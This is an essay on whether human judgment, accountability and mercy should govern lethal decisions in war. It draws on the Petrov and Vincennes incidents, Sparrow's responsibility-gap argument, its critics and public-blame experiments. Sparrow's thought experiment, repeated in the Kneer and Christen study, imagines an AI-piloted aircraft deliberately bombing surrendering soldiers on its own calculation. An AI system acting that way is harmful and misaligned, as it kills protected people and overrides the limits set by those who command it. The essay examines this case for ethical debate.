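# Human judgment, responsibility and mercy in war when machines may judge more accurately

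## What is at issue when a machine may judge better than a soldier

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the order to attack to a person. Armed forces now have both, which has sharpened an old question about what a decision to kill requires of whoever makes it. Some philosophers, lawyers and soldiers hold that the decision must be made by a person, who can answer for the death, see the target as a fellow human being and choose to spare him. Others hold that correct judgment matters most, so whoever makes fewer mistakes should decide, even if that is a machine.

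Two incidents from the 1980s pull in opposite directions on this question.

### Petrov and the Vincennes

Early on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw the word "launch" on his screen. Four more alerts followed. By his own account, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov's job was only to report an American strike to his superiors, and the protocol was to go by the computer readouts. He rang headquarters and reported a malfunction. After twenty-three minutes nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight on cloud tops as missile launches, and a program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed to do so.

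Petrov doubted the alarm because he expected a real attack to be large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles could not do that. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, and he distrusted how smoothly the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. But he was never certain, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that an alert had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters, and Petrov added a human judgment of it. The popular story, in which he alone stood between the alarm and a nuclear war, is therefore exaggerated.

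Five years later, a crew misjudged an aircraft that its machine had tracked correctly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the system's tapes. They show an aircraft inside its assigned air corridor, transmitting a civilian code and climbing steadily until the missiles hit it. But Captain Will Rogers's crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was closing on the ship, gaining speed and losing height. He turned the firing key, and two missiles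 killed all 290 people on the airliner.

The investigators traced part of this to a setting on one console. An operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the zone his equipment was interrogating followed the aircraft only if he moved it by hand. The zone stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, where the equipment probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced an F-14. In the last minute, another sailor called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console must have shown it rising. Two Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that a man who is sure he faces an attack unconsciously fits the data to it. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through as it fell to the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

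Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that if Rogers had relied on the system's data alone he "might not have engaged". This conclusion supports trusting machines over crews, but it needs qualifying. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement that Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another. He also thought it unlikely that the false report of a descent had been decisive, though General George Crist of US Central Command thought it may have been pivotal. An operator had also labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast, apparently under a standing rule, and a machine applying that rule would have given it the same label.

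Not everyone at sea that morning misjudged the contact. On USS Sides, a nearby frigate, two sailors thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and the captain judged it no threat.

It also matters that the armed forces investigated themselves. According to the investigation's record, the Vincennes's crew told the aircraft that the ship was in international waters. But ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American archive of diplomatic history, places the ship in Iranian waters, pursuing gunboats.

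Even human error and machine error are hard to separate here. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents that includes the Vincennes among its four cases, argues that the ways armed forces buy and develop such systems "set end-users up to fail". It traces the fault to early design decisions, made with too little advice from the sailors and soldiers who would use the systems. People also wrote the Soviet satellite program. The two incidents therefore give no error rate for people or for machines. They do show that a person can prevent a faulty machine from causing a bad decision, and that people can decide badly when a machine has supplied better data than they used.

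### The steps of an attack

"The decision to kill" is shorthand for finding a possible target, identifying it, judging whether the law permits an attack, weighing the possible harm to civilians, giving the order and firing. People and machines can divide these steps in many ways.

| Step | On the Vincennes | With a decision-support system | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The radar detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles | Software searches sensor data | The weapon's sensors search an area |
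| Identify | Operators reported an F-14 | Software proposes a target, and a person accepts or rejects it | The weapon compares what it senses with a stored description |
| Judge lawfulness | The captain, under his rules of engagement | A person | A person in general terms before activation; afterwards only whatever tests the designers built in |
| Weigh civilian harm | The question fell away once the crew believed in a fighter | A person, perhaps with an estimate from software | A person before activation, for the area and period as a whole |
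| Order | The captain, after his superior concurred | A person | Activation takes the place of an order |
| Fire | The captain turned the key | A person, or a weapon on a person's order | The weapon |

Rules of engagement, which appear in the table, are a force's own orders on when its members may fire, and they are often stricter than the law. In the Vincennes column, the wrong answer at the second step undermined every later step, because a captain who believes he is shooting at a fighter has no reason to consider harm to passengers.

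Writers often describe human involvement in a weapon's decisions in terms of a "loop". *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, defines a weapon with a human in the loop as one that does nothing until someone acts, such as a pistol. With a human on the loop, the machine makes some decisions and a person can step in. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has switched it on. The entry concedes that the last two differ in degree. A commander can switch off a sentry gun, but while it runs it picks its own targets. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome act too fast for people to follow and correct them well.

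The International Committee of the Red Cross avoids the puzzle by defining autonomy by the functions a machine performs. In the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human intervention, where selecting covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. Such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence. Some defences against incoming missiles and rockets already met the definition in 2018, as did some loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike. As far as the ICRC knew, the sentry guns then in service still needed a person's authorisation to fire.

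An autonomous weapon changes when people judge and what they judge. Someone still decides to use it, but his decision covers a kind of target, an area and a span of time. According to an Anews explainer on the UN talks, he may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. With a decision-support system, a person decides about the particular target, at least on paper. How much of that judgment is his own depends on how readily he follows the machine's advice even against the evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

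### What the law demands, and where mercy begins

A lawful target is a person or object that the laws of war permit a soldier to attack. The rule of distinction requires soldiers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain. Another rule protects fighters who are out of action, or *hors de combat*. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, these are fighters who are held by the enemy, who clearly show that they mean to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They are protected only as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

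These rules require different kinds of judgment, which affects what it could mean for a machine to judge better. Whether an aircraft is an airliner is a matter of fact that anyone can check afterwards. Whether a man who lowers his rifle means to surrender is also a matter of fact, but the fact is about his intention. There is no agreed scale for what counts as "excessive". Two conscientious commanders may weigh the same expected deaths against the same bridge and disagree, without any later discovery showing which of them was wrong. The claim that a machine errs less is therefore clearest for identification and least clear for proportionality.

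Mercy is a separate matter. It is a decision to spare someone whom one is permitted to kill. A soldier who holds his fire because the man in his sights has raised his hands is obeying the law, since shooting him would be a crime. If the same man is asleep beside his rifle or washing in a stream, he generally remains a lawful target, and a soldier who spares him for the man's own sake shows mercy. A soldier who holds fire on a lawful target only because his rules of engagement forbid him to shoot is obeying orders.

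Doubt is different again. Petrov disbelieved his screen; he did not spare anybody. Rogers was being cautious about the facts when he let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark, where he had said he would engage it. His ship had picked up no radar signals to match a fighter. Petrov's own explanation is mostly an inference from evidence, which a machine with the right information could in principle have drawn too, although people sometimes cite him as proof that war needs a human heart. Mercy is harder to describe as an inference, since the merciful soldier may have every fact right and know that he is allowed to fire.

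### Causing a death, answering for it, paying for it

The missiles that Rogers fired killed 290 people, but whether he was accountable for their deaths is a separate question. Accountability means that others can blame a person, demand an explanation and punish them for what they did. Rogers faced a demand for explanation, because he was a party to a formal investigation and gave testimony. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct among US naval personnel and recommended no discipline. Crist issued a non-punitive letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the report of a descent without checking it, but Crowe advised against the letter and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. When the findings were released, Carlucci and Crowe said that Iran bore a heavy responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

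The President offered the victims' families money "for humanitarian reasons", in the words of a US Department of Justice opinion, and *ex gratia*, that is, without admitting any legal duty to pay. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay Iran $131.8 million to settle several disputes, including the case over the airliner before the International Court of Justice. Of this, $61.8 million was for the settlement of that case, according to an award of the Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal (1996). A state can thus pay compensation for a killing without punishing anyone for it, and it could do the same if a machine had chosen the target.

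An inquiry that hears a captain and excuses him still differs from one in which no person made the decision. Critics of autonomous weapons fear a "responsibility gap", in which a machine chose the act and no person can fairly be held responsible for the wrong. But a human being was present at every decisive step before Flight 655 was shot down, and the victims' families gained little from that. Keeping a person in charge makes accountability possible but does not guarantee that anyone will enforce it.

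### Two ways of being wrong

A mistaken attack, which engineers who test detection systems would call a false positive, is an attack on someone who was not a lawful target. The opposite error is to miss a real threat, and the crew of the Vincennes had reason to fear doing so. In May 1987 Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules which stressed that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Machines miss threats too. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, and 28 American soldiers died in their barracks. A timing error in the battery's software had grown worse the longer the computer ran. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew of the flaw and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect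 anyone to run the system for so long without a restart.

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *T* the harm of ignoring a real threat and *M* the harm of a mistaken attack. Attacking does less expected harm than waiting only if *p* × *T* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *M*, that is, if *p* is greater than *M* / (*M* + *T*). At Petrov's even odds, raising the alarm would have made sense only if missing a real strike was worse than helping to start a nuclear war because of a reflection. The formula leaves out the law, which does not let a commander trade civilian lives freely against his own crew's. Under the First Additional Protocol, soldiers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one.

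"Errs less" can mean two things. A weapon whose makers set it to fire only when a target is very probably hostile will make fewer mistaken attacks than a frightened crew, but it will also let more real attackers through. This changes the threshold for firing, and an order to the crew could achieve something similar. A weapon that tells airliners from fighters more reliably can reduce both kinds of error, and only then is it a better judge in the sense relevant to the dispute.

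### Two questions and four views

There are two separate questions at issue. The first is whether responsibility in war requires people to be accountable to one another and to have empathy for those they may kill. The second is whether armed forces should prefer a human decision even when a machine errs less. Someone might think that only people can bear responsibility and still accept a loss of responsibility in exchange for fewer civilian deaths.

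According to the ICRC, the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons rests on their results. The most enduring arguments against them concern human agency, dignity and moral responsibility, and would still apply however much the technology improved. Four views have grown out of this disagreement, and a person can hold more than one. The first is that a person must answer for every death in war, because victims and their families have a claim to someone they can question and blame. The second is that killing must remain a relation between persons, in which the one who kills recognises the other as a human being. The third is that someone in the chain of decision must be able to show mercy, which even perfect obedience to the law does not provide. The fourth is that the more accurate judge should decide, whether person or machine, because the greatest interest of the people under attack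 is in not being killed by mistake.

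## The view that a person must answer for every death

The families of the passengers on Flight 655 could name the man who turned the firing key. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that a weapon with enough autonomy would leave victims' families with no one to name, and that this is reason enough not to use one. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, imagined an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The system has full information about what the soldiers are doing and bombs them for a reason, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other enemy soldiers. A court would try a human pilot who did this, and Sparrow asked whom it should try when there is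 no pilot.

His argument has five steps:

1. A just war requires that others can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers neither control nor predict, so they are not responsible for those choices.
3. The commander who sends the weapon out does not control its choices either, so he is not responsible for them.
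4. Nobody can punish a machine in a sense that matters morally, so the machine is not responsible.
5. The weapon's killings therefore leave nobody to hold responsible, and it is unjust to use it.

Sparrow's main moral claim is his first premise, that we owe it even to an enemy that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill him, or is at least a person whom others can hold responsible. In his view, an army that fails to meet this condition treats its enemies like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. The condition also has a practical purpose, since a rule against killing prisoners has little force if prosecutors can never find anyone who broke it. The idea is older than the debate about robots. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is a standard modern work on the ethics of war, wrote that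 if there are recognisable war crimes, "there must be recognizable criminals" (quoted in Champagne and Tonkens, *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, 2013).

Sparrow accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents with no culprit, and he regards them as regrettable failures of justice. But he objects to a weapon whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, because the person who lays a mine doesn't decide who will step on it.

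Sparrow accepts that the programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes over the responsibility by using it anyway. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may do things that its makers neither intended nor foresaw. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Andreas Matthias described this problem in the 2004 article that gave the responsibility gap its name. He wrote that with machines that learn, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Himmelreich 2019, *Responsibility for Killer Robots*).

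Armed forces would rather hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow finds the comparison odd because a gunner picks the target and accepts that the shell may miss it, while an autonomous weapon picks the target itself. Armies want such weapons partly because they hope for more reliable attacks than shells allow. If the machine is really choosing, the commander faces blame, and perhaps prison, for a choice he did not make.

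The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. We could fine it, lock it up or scrap it, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. If we later learned that another machine had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the innocent one. A machine like that would be a moral person. It was built to spare soldiers, but sending it to war in their place would save nobody from danger, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

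Sparrow compares the intelligent weapons he has in mind to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes choices that his commander does not control, but is too young to be fully responsible for them. Some agents fall between mere tools and full moral agents in this way. They have too much autonomy for whoever sent them to be responsible for their acts, but too little moral understanding to be responsible themselves. Sparrow expects intelligent weapons to become agents of this kind and remain so for the foreseeable future. An army could still blame the commanding officer, but it would then be unjust to the officer instead of to the victims.

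This limits the argument a good deal. An autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense need not form any goals, and a gun that shoots down missiles has none. Sparrow concedes that the weapons of 2007 were still like long-range artillery that may go astray. But he also asks whether we can still hold a pilot responsible for firing at something that an AI wrongly marked on his screen as an enemy.

### Why blame may need a person to receive it

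A sceptic could ask why anyone has to answer for a death if engineers can repair the machine and prevent the next one. The best-known answer comes from P. F. Strawson's lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which is about human relations in general, not weapons. Strawson started from how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are what Strawson called reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. We can also take what he called an objective attitude to someone, as a doctor may to a severely deluded patient, and consider how to treat, manage or restrain him. On this account, holding people responsible means being disposed to respond to them with reactive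 attitudes. Only the objective attitude makes sense towards a weapon that has killed prisoners. Its owners can recall, repair or destroy it, but it showed the prisoners no ill will that their families could resent.

Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) argues that blame is a demand addressed to a person, made with the authority that people have over one another as moral equals. The demand makes sense only if he can recognise that authority and hold himself to what is demanded. Someone who does so feels guilt, explains what he did, and may apologise and try to make amends. Software can produce the words of an apology, but on Darwall's view they would be empty unless whatever produced them understood the wrong and regretted it.

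These accounts support Sparrow's claim about machines where his own defence is weak. His argument from punishment assumes that punishment requires suffering. Yet he admits in a note that this may not be so if the purpose of punishment is to reform the offender, and one can certainly reform a machine by rewriting its software. If blame has to address someone who can understand it, a machine is not a suitable target for blame, whichever theory of punishment is right. Strawson and Darwall explain what kind of being can bear responsibility, but they do not show that somebody must be to blame for every death in war, and families already grieve for people killed in floods without having anyone to resent.

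Another philosopher, John Danaher, argued in 2016 that when something causes terrible harm, people want to find someone responsible and punish them. If autonomous machines cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment, there is no proper target for that desire, which Danaher called a "retribution gap". He feared that people would then pick scapegoats, and that manufacturers or users might deliberately shift the blame to the machine. Trust in the rule of law might also suffer if the desire often went unsatisfied. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) set out his argument and test part of it. They add that the desire to punish might instead adapt too far to blameless machines, and people could lose the inclination to punish even where a human being can and should bear responsibility.

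Suppose a machine kills a man who was trying to surrender, and his family receives compensation and a technical report. The report may show which sensor reading led to which output, but the family has nobody who can explain why he decided to kill their son, nobody to confront or forgive, and nobody who is ashamed of the killing. No trial establishes publicly that the death was a wrong rather than a misfortune. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, adds that a responsibility gap can make it difficult to seek even compensation.

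How much of this is a real loss depends on one's view of retribution. Danaher believes wrongdoers deserve to suffer, so for him an unpunished wrong is bad in itself. Someone who thinks punishment is justified only by its good effects may be glad to see the desire for it fade. The loss of an explanation and an apology is harder to dismiss, because even people who do not want anyone imprisoned want those.

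### The commander who takes the risk

Several critics think Sparrow excused the commander too readily. Alex Leveringhaus, in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), replied that a person who knowingly exposes others to a risk is responsible for doing so. On this view, a commander who sends out a weapon knowing it might wrongly attack someone is responsible even if he cannot foresee whom it will attack.

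Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. The children chose whom to shoot, at least in part, yet nobody hesitates to hold Kony and his lieutenants responsible for the killings. Kony's army had a criminal purpose, but Simpson and Müller think the point also holds for legitimate tasks. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets him drive off alone is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent. They accept that gaps in responsibility exist elsewhere. Nobody had armed the two ten-year-olds who murdered the toddler James Bulger in Britain in 1993 or sent them out to kill, and nobody was fully responsible for his death, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it.

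This seems right about child soldiers, and it weakens Sparrow's general claim that an agent's own choice frees whoever sent it from responsibility. But he has an answer, because negligence means entrusting a task to something that is not up to it. If years of testing have shown that a weapon makes fewer mistaken attacks than the soldiers it replaces, a commander who uses it is not negligent, and may even be doing what a careful officer should. So the worse the machine, the easier it is to find someone to blame. The gap in responsibility is likely to be widest for very good machines, where the case for use is strongest, because no one may be to blame for the few wrongful deaths they still cause.

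Johannes Himmelreich's reply is designed for this situation, since it does not require the commander to have done anything wrong. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control, and offers a demanding definition of it. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order he could give such that:

- if he gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
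- if he did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a compound at a set time controls whether the compound is bombed. If he orders it to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, he does not control whether it hits a particular column of men, because in slightly different circumstances it would have attacked something else, or nothing. But he does control whether a weapon that may bomb somebody patrols the region. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and argues that control over it is enough for responsibility.

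To support this, Himmelreich imagines a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him on that ground. Because the killer's intentions are evil and the officer's may be good, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the rescue is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The leader may have decided well and deserve no blame, but he still has to answer for the decision by explaining why he took the risk and perhaps apologising to those who suffered from it.

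Himmelreich holds that a careful commander whose weapon kills prisoners is answerable for the deaths but not blameworthy, while a reckless one is both. The prisoners' families therefore have someone to question even if the machine is very good. The argument applies only to commanders who had a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon, so it may not apply to a junior officer who was told to switch it on.

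Sparrow's best response is that the officer can tell the family why he sent a weapon on patrol, but not why it killed men with their hands up. He had no reason for those killings and would have forbidden them. If relatives are owed the reasons for a death, an account of the risk gives them only part of that.

I find this response less convincing than it first looks, given what Sparrow himself accepts about artillery.

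Sparrow holds a gunner responsible for a stray shell even though the gunner cannot explain why it hit one house and not the next. He sees the case of the prisoners as different because something chose them as targets, which did not happen with the house. His argument therefore depends on whether a machine's selection of a target is the kind of choice that takes responsibility away from the person who sent the machine. Sparrow himself does not think it is when a weapon matches sensor readings to a stored description.

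### Signing for the machine in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens accept nearly everything in Sparrow's argument, including that neither the programmer nor the machine can bear the blame. They also agree that it would be unfair for an army to assign the blame to an officer afterwards. But they argue that a person of high rank, such as a president or a general, could agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, partly in return for its prestige. The person need not have caused the particular act. Ship's captains already accept blame for what their officers do, even when no clear causal chain leads back to them.

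Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, and their proposal might limit their use. A leader who expects to be punished for a machine's crimes has a strong motive to test it well or not use it at all. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign an agreement to accept this responsibility. If none would, nobody should deploy the weapons.

Consent does seem to answer the complaint about fairness, because nobody can object to a burden he freely took on with full knowledge of it. Sparrow's wording also gives the proposal some support, since he asks only that someone "accept responsibility" or be capable of bearing it. But consent cannot make the signatory guilty, just as a father who volunteered to serve his son's prison sentence would not become the offender. Unlike the father, the signatory also decided to use the weapon. That decision makes him responsible, as Leveringhaus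 and Himmelreich say, and the signature mainly prevents him from denying it. Families often struggle to find out who decided what, and a name on a public document would spare them the search.

### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller go further and reject the premise that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. They begin with the example of a bridge, which engineers must build to a required degree of reliability (its "tolerance level"), inspectors must check, and drivers must use within its weight limit. The builders are to blame if the bridge falls because they put too much sand in the concrete. But perhaps nobody is to blame if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, because making a bridge strong enough for every flood would waste money that could do more good elsewhere.

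They divide responsibility for weapons in the same way. Governments must set and enforce the standard, engineers must meet it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who fails to do his part is to blame for the deaths that follow. But suppose everyone does his part and the weapon still attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. If the standard rightly allows for that, nobody is to blame for those deaths, although they are tragic and the victims had a right not to be attacked.

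Whether a standard may allow for any such deaths is a question about the fair distribution of risk. Simpson and Müller take an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and add two policies, G and H.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
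| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times less safe than they were, and they could reasonably object. G's benefits are unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. H would be fairer than G if it were available. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G. The country that uses them takes its soldiers off the battlefield. The other side's civilians still face some danger, but less than human soldiers would have posed, so those civilians would have no good reason to object.

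The argument therefore requires that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. Simpson and Müller leave open how often weapons will meet the first requirement. They expect it to be easiest to meet in the air, under water, in space and in nearly uninhabited country, and they think it feasible for weapons that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery. They conclude that governments should regulate the weapons instead of banning them.

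Sparrow could reply that this addresses what people ask before a war, but not what they ask after a death. A patient may agree to an operation because it is safer than his illness, but if he dies, his family will still expect the surgeon to talk to them. The bridge is also an imperfect comparison, because a falling bridge does not select its victims. These are fair points, but they more clearly support a duty to investigate and explain deaths than a ban on the weapons. Sparrow presents responsibility as a necessary condition of fighting justly, so on his view it cannot be traded against lives. If the weapons would kill fewer civilians, his principle would still require an army to forgo them and accept the extra deaths so that someone could answer for each one. It is not obvious that the civilians at risk would want this.

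### Money, apologies and the rarity of punishment

A state can pay for what its weapons do, as the United States did for Flight 655. Simpson and Müller note that the maker of a useful drug may owe compensation for its side effects without being to blame for them. Money cannot meet Sparrow's requirement that relatives learn who was responsible, and for what reasons, but a state can also open its records, and a minister can apologise in person. Some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, hold that organised groups can be responsible in their own right, which would make the state itself the wrongdoer. Champagne and Tonkens are sceptical about the parallel case of companies, arguing that a fine punishes a company only because it hurts the people who own it or work for it. When a government pays damages out of taxes, it is doubtful that the payment hurts anyone involved in the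 killing.

Armed forces often do not punish people who kill wrongly, which is awkward for defenders of human decisions. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and the courts martial convicted one man, Lieutenant William Calley. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon disciplined nobody. A few notorious cases do not show how often wrongful killings go unpunished, and some killings go unpunished because they were honest mistakes.

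Strictly speaking, Sparrow's principle survives such cases, because it requires only that someone *can* bear responsibility. He distinguishes a culprit whom we happen to be unable to punish from a case in which punishment makes no sense. An officer who escapes trial today may face one in twenty years, and journalists and historians can judge him in the meantime. But such cases weaken the contrast between human and machine decisions, since the person who could answer for a killing may never have to, and the same is true of the commander who could answer for the risk when a machine decides.

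### Whom people blame

Sparrow wrote that people typically "baulk" at the thought of a morally responsible machine. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested this psychological claim with Sparrow's own scenario. They recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers. This left 307 participants, with 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Everyone read about a General Smith who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others read that it was EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They then rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

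Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they held the human pilot more responsible than the machine. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. In a draft of the same paper, Kneer and Christen (2023) put the average at 0.89, which is large by the usual conventions. Still, the machine's average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint in Japan.

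Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent a machine, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations in the three countries. American and German participants clearly held him responsible for the machine's crime, but not clearly for the human pilot's. Japanese participants held him responsible in both cases. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the all-human team and the one with a machine pilot. People seem to have assigned about the same total responsibility in both cases, but to have shifted some of it from the pilot to the general when the pilot was a machine.

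Kneer and Christen also write that people partly excuse human superiors who work with machines. Their participants held a general who sent a machine less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself, but more responsible than a general who sent a human pilot. Only the first comparison supports the claim. They also cite an experiment by Till Feier and colleagues (2022) in which superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person. Kneer and Christen did not ask about punishment themselves, so their results do not establish that people wanted retribution, which Danaher's argument requires.

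In "AI in the Sky" (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues asked the public about a different military case, in which a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had to decide whether to strike a terrorist compound at the risk of killing a child. Of those who read about the AI, 72 per cent were comfortable judging it morally, compared with 51 per cent for the drone. Those who were willing to judge applied the same standard to people and machines, and more than 80 per cent said that the strike should go ahead. But they blamed people and machines differently. Malle and colleagues suggest that people readily see a human pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify what he does, and are slower to see a machine that way.

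Such findings cannot establish who is responsible. A storm that sinks a ship is not guilty, even if most people blame it. Participants may have credited EMEX2 with malice or recklessness that no such system has, or they may have talked about it as people talk about a car that refuses to start. The scenario encouraged them by describing a machine that makes its own decisions. The experiments do bear on Danaher's prediction that people will look for a target to blame. Participants apparently found several, including a machine that cannot answer for its actions, so a commander who wanted to shift blame onto his machine might have some success.

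This evidence is also limited because it comes from one story and three rich democracies. The bombing was a deliberate crime, whereas the dispute about accuracy is mostly about mistakes. The participants also had nothing at stake. A family that had lost a son in that column might care much less about how to divide responsibility than about whether the general would meet them.

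## The view that killing must remain a relation between persons

Some philosophers think that an attack can wrong its target because of how the attacker related to him at the time, even if someone answers for the killing afterwards, as a general might by meeting the families of the dead. They draw on *War and Massacre* (1972), an essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel that discusses Vietnam and Hiroshima but not robots. Nagel argued that there are things one may not do to a person in war, whatever the benefits. He held that these limits exist because war is a relation between persons, so a fighter owes a justification to the particular people he attacks as well as to the world at large.

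On this account, hostile treatment must respond to something about the person who receives it. A candidate who thinks his rival would be a disaster in office may attack the rival's policies. But if he blackmails the rival by threatening to reveal that the rival's wife is an alcoholic, he uses something unrelated to their dispute. Nagel applied the same idea to war. A soldier who machine-guns a man throwing grenades at him is responding directly to the threat the man poses. If the soldier shot the man's wife and children to distract him, he would be attacking the man through people who threaten nobody.

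This rests on a broader principle, that anything a person deliberately does to someone else must be "aimed at him as a subject". The attack should express an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. As a rough test, Nagel asked what the attacker could say to his victim. An attacker can say "It's either you or me" while bayoneting a soldier, but he can't tell the people of Hiroshima that he is burning them to give their government a reason to surrender. An attacker who has no such relation to his victims and merely takes the easiest path to a goal turns killing into "a purely bureaucratic operation".

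None of this requires anger or blame. A soldier may deeply regret killing a conscript who drives a tank at him and still be justified, because the justification depends on the harm the conscript threatens and not on whether he deserves to die. The principle also limits how soldiers may fight. Nagel condemned napalm and flamethrowers because they injure the man far more than is needed to stop him as a soldier. His account explains these limits better than it explains the permission to kill, since he admitted in a note that he was not sure why soldiers may try to kill their attackers instead of only trying to stop them.

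### Who kills when a robot fires

Nine years after his argument about responsibility, Sparrow (2016) used this principle to argue against autonomous weapons in *Robots and respect*. He had come to think that machines might distinguish military from civilian objects more reliably than people do in some settings, such as combat between aircraft or against submarines, so he wanted an objection that would apply even to an accurate weapon. A soldier who applies the rule of distinction acknowledges the person in his sights either as a combatant or as someone with a right not to be attacked. Sparrow wrote that when a machine sorts people into the same two groups, it acknowledges nothing about them, and in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

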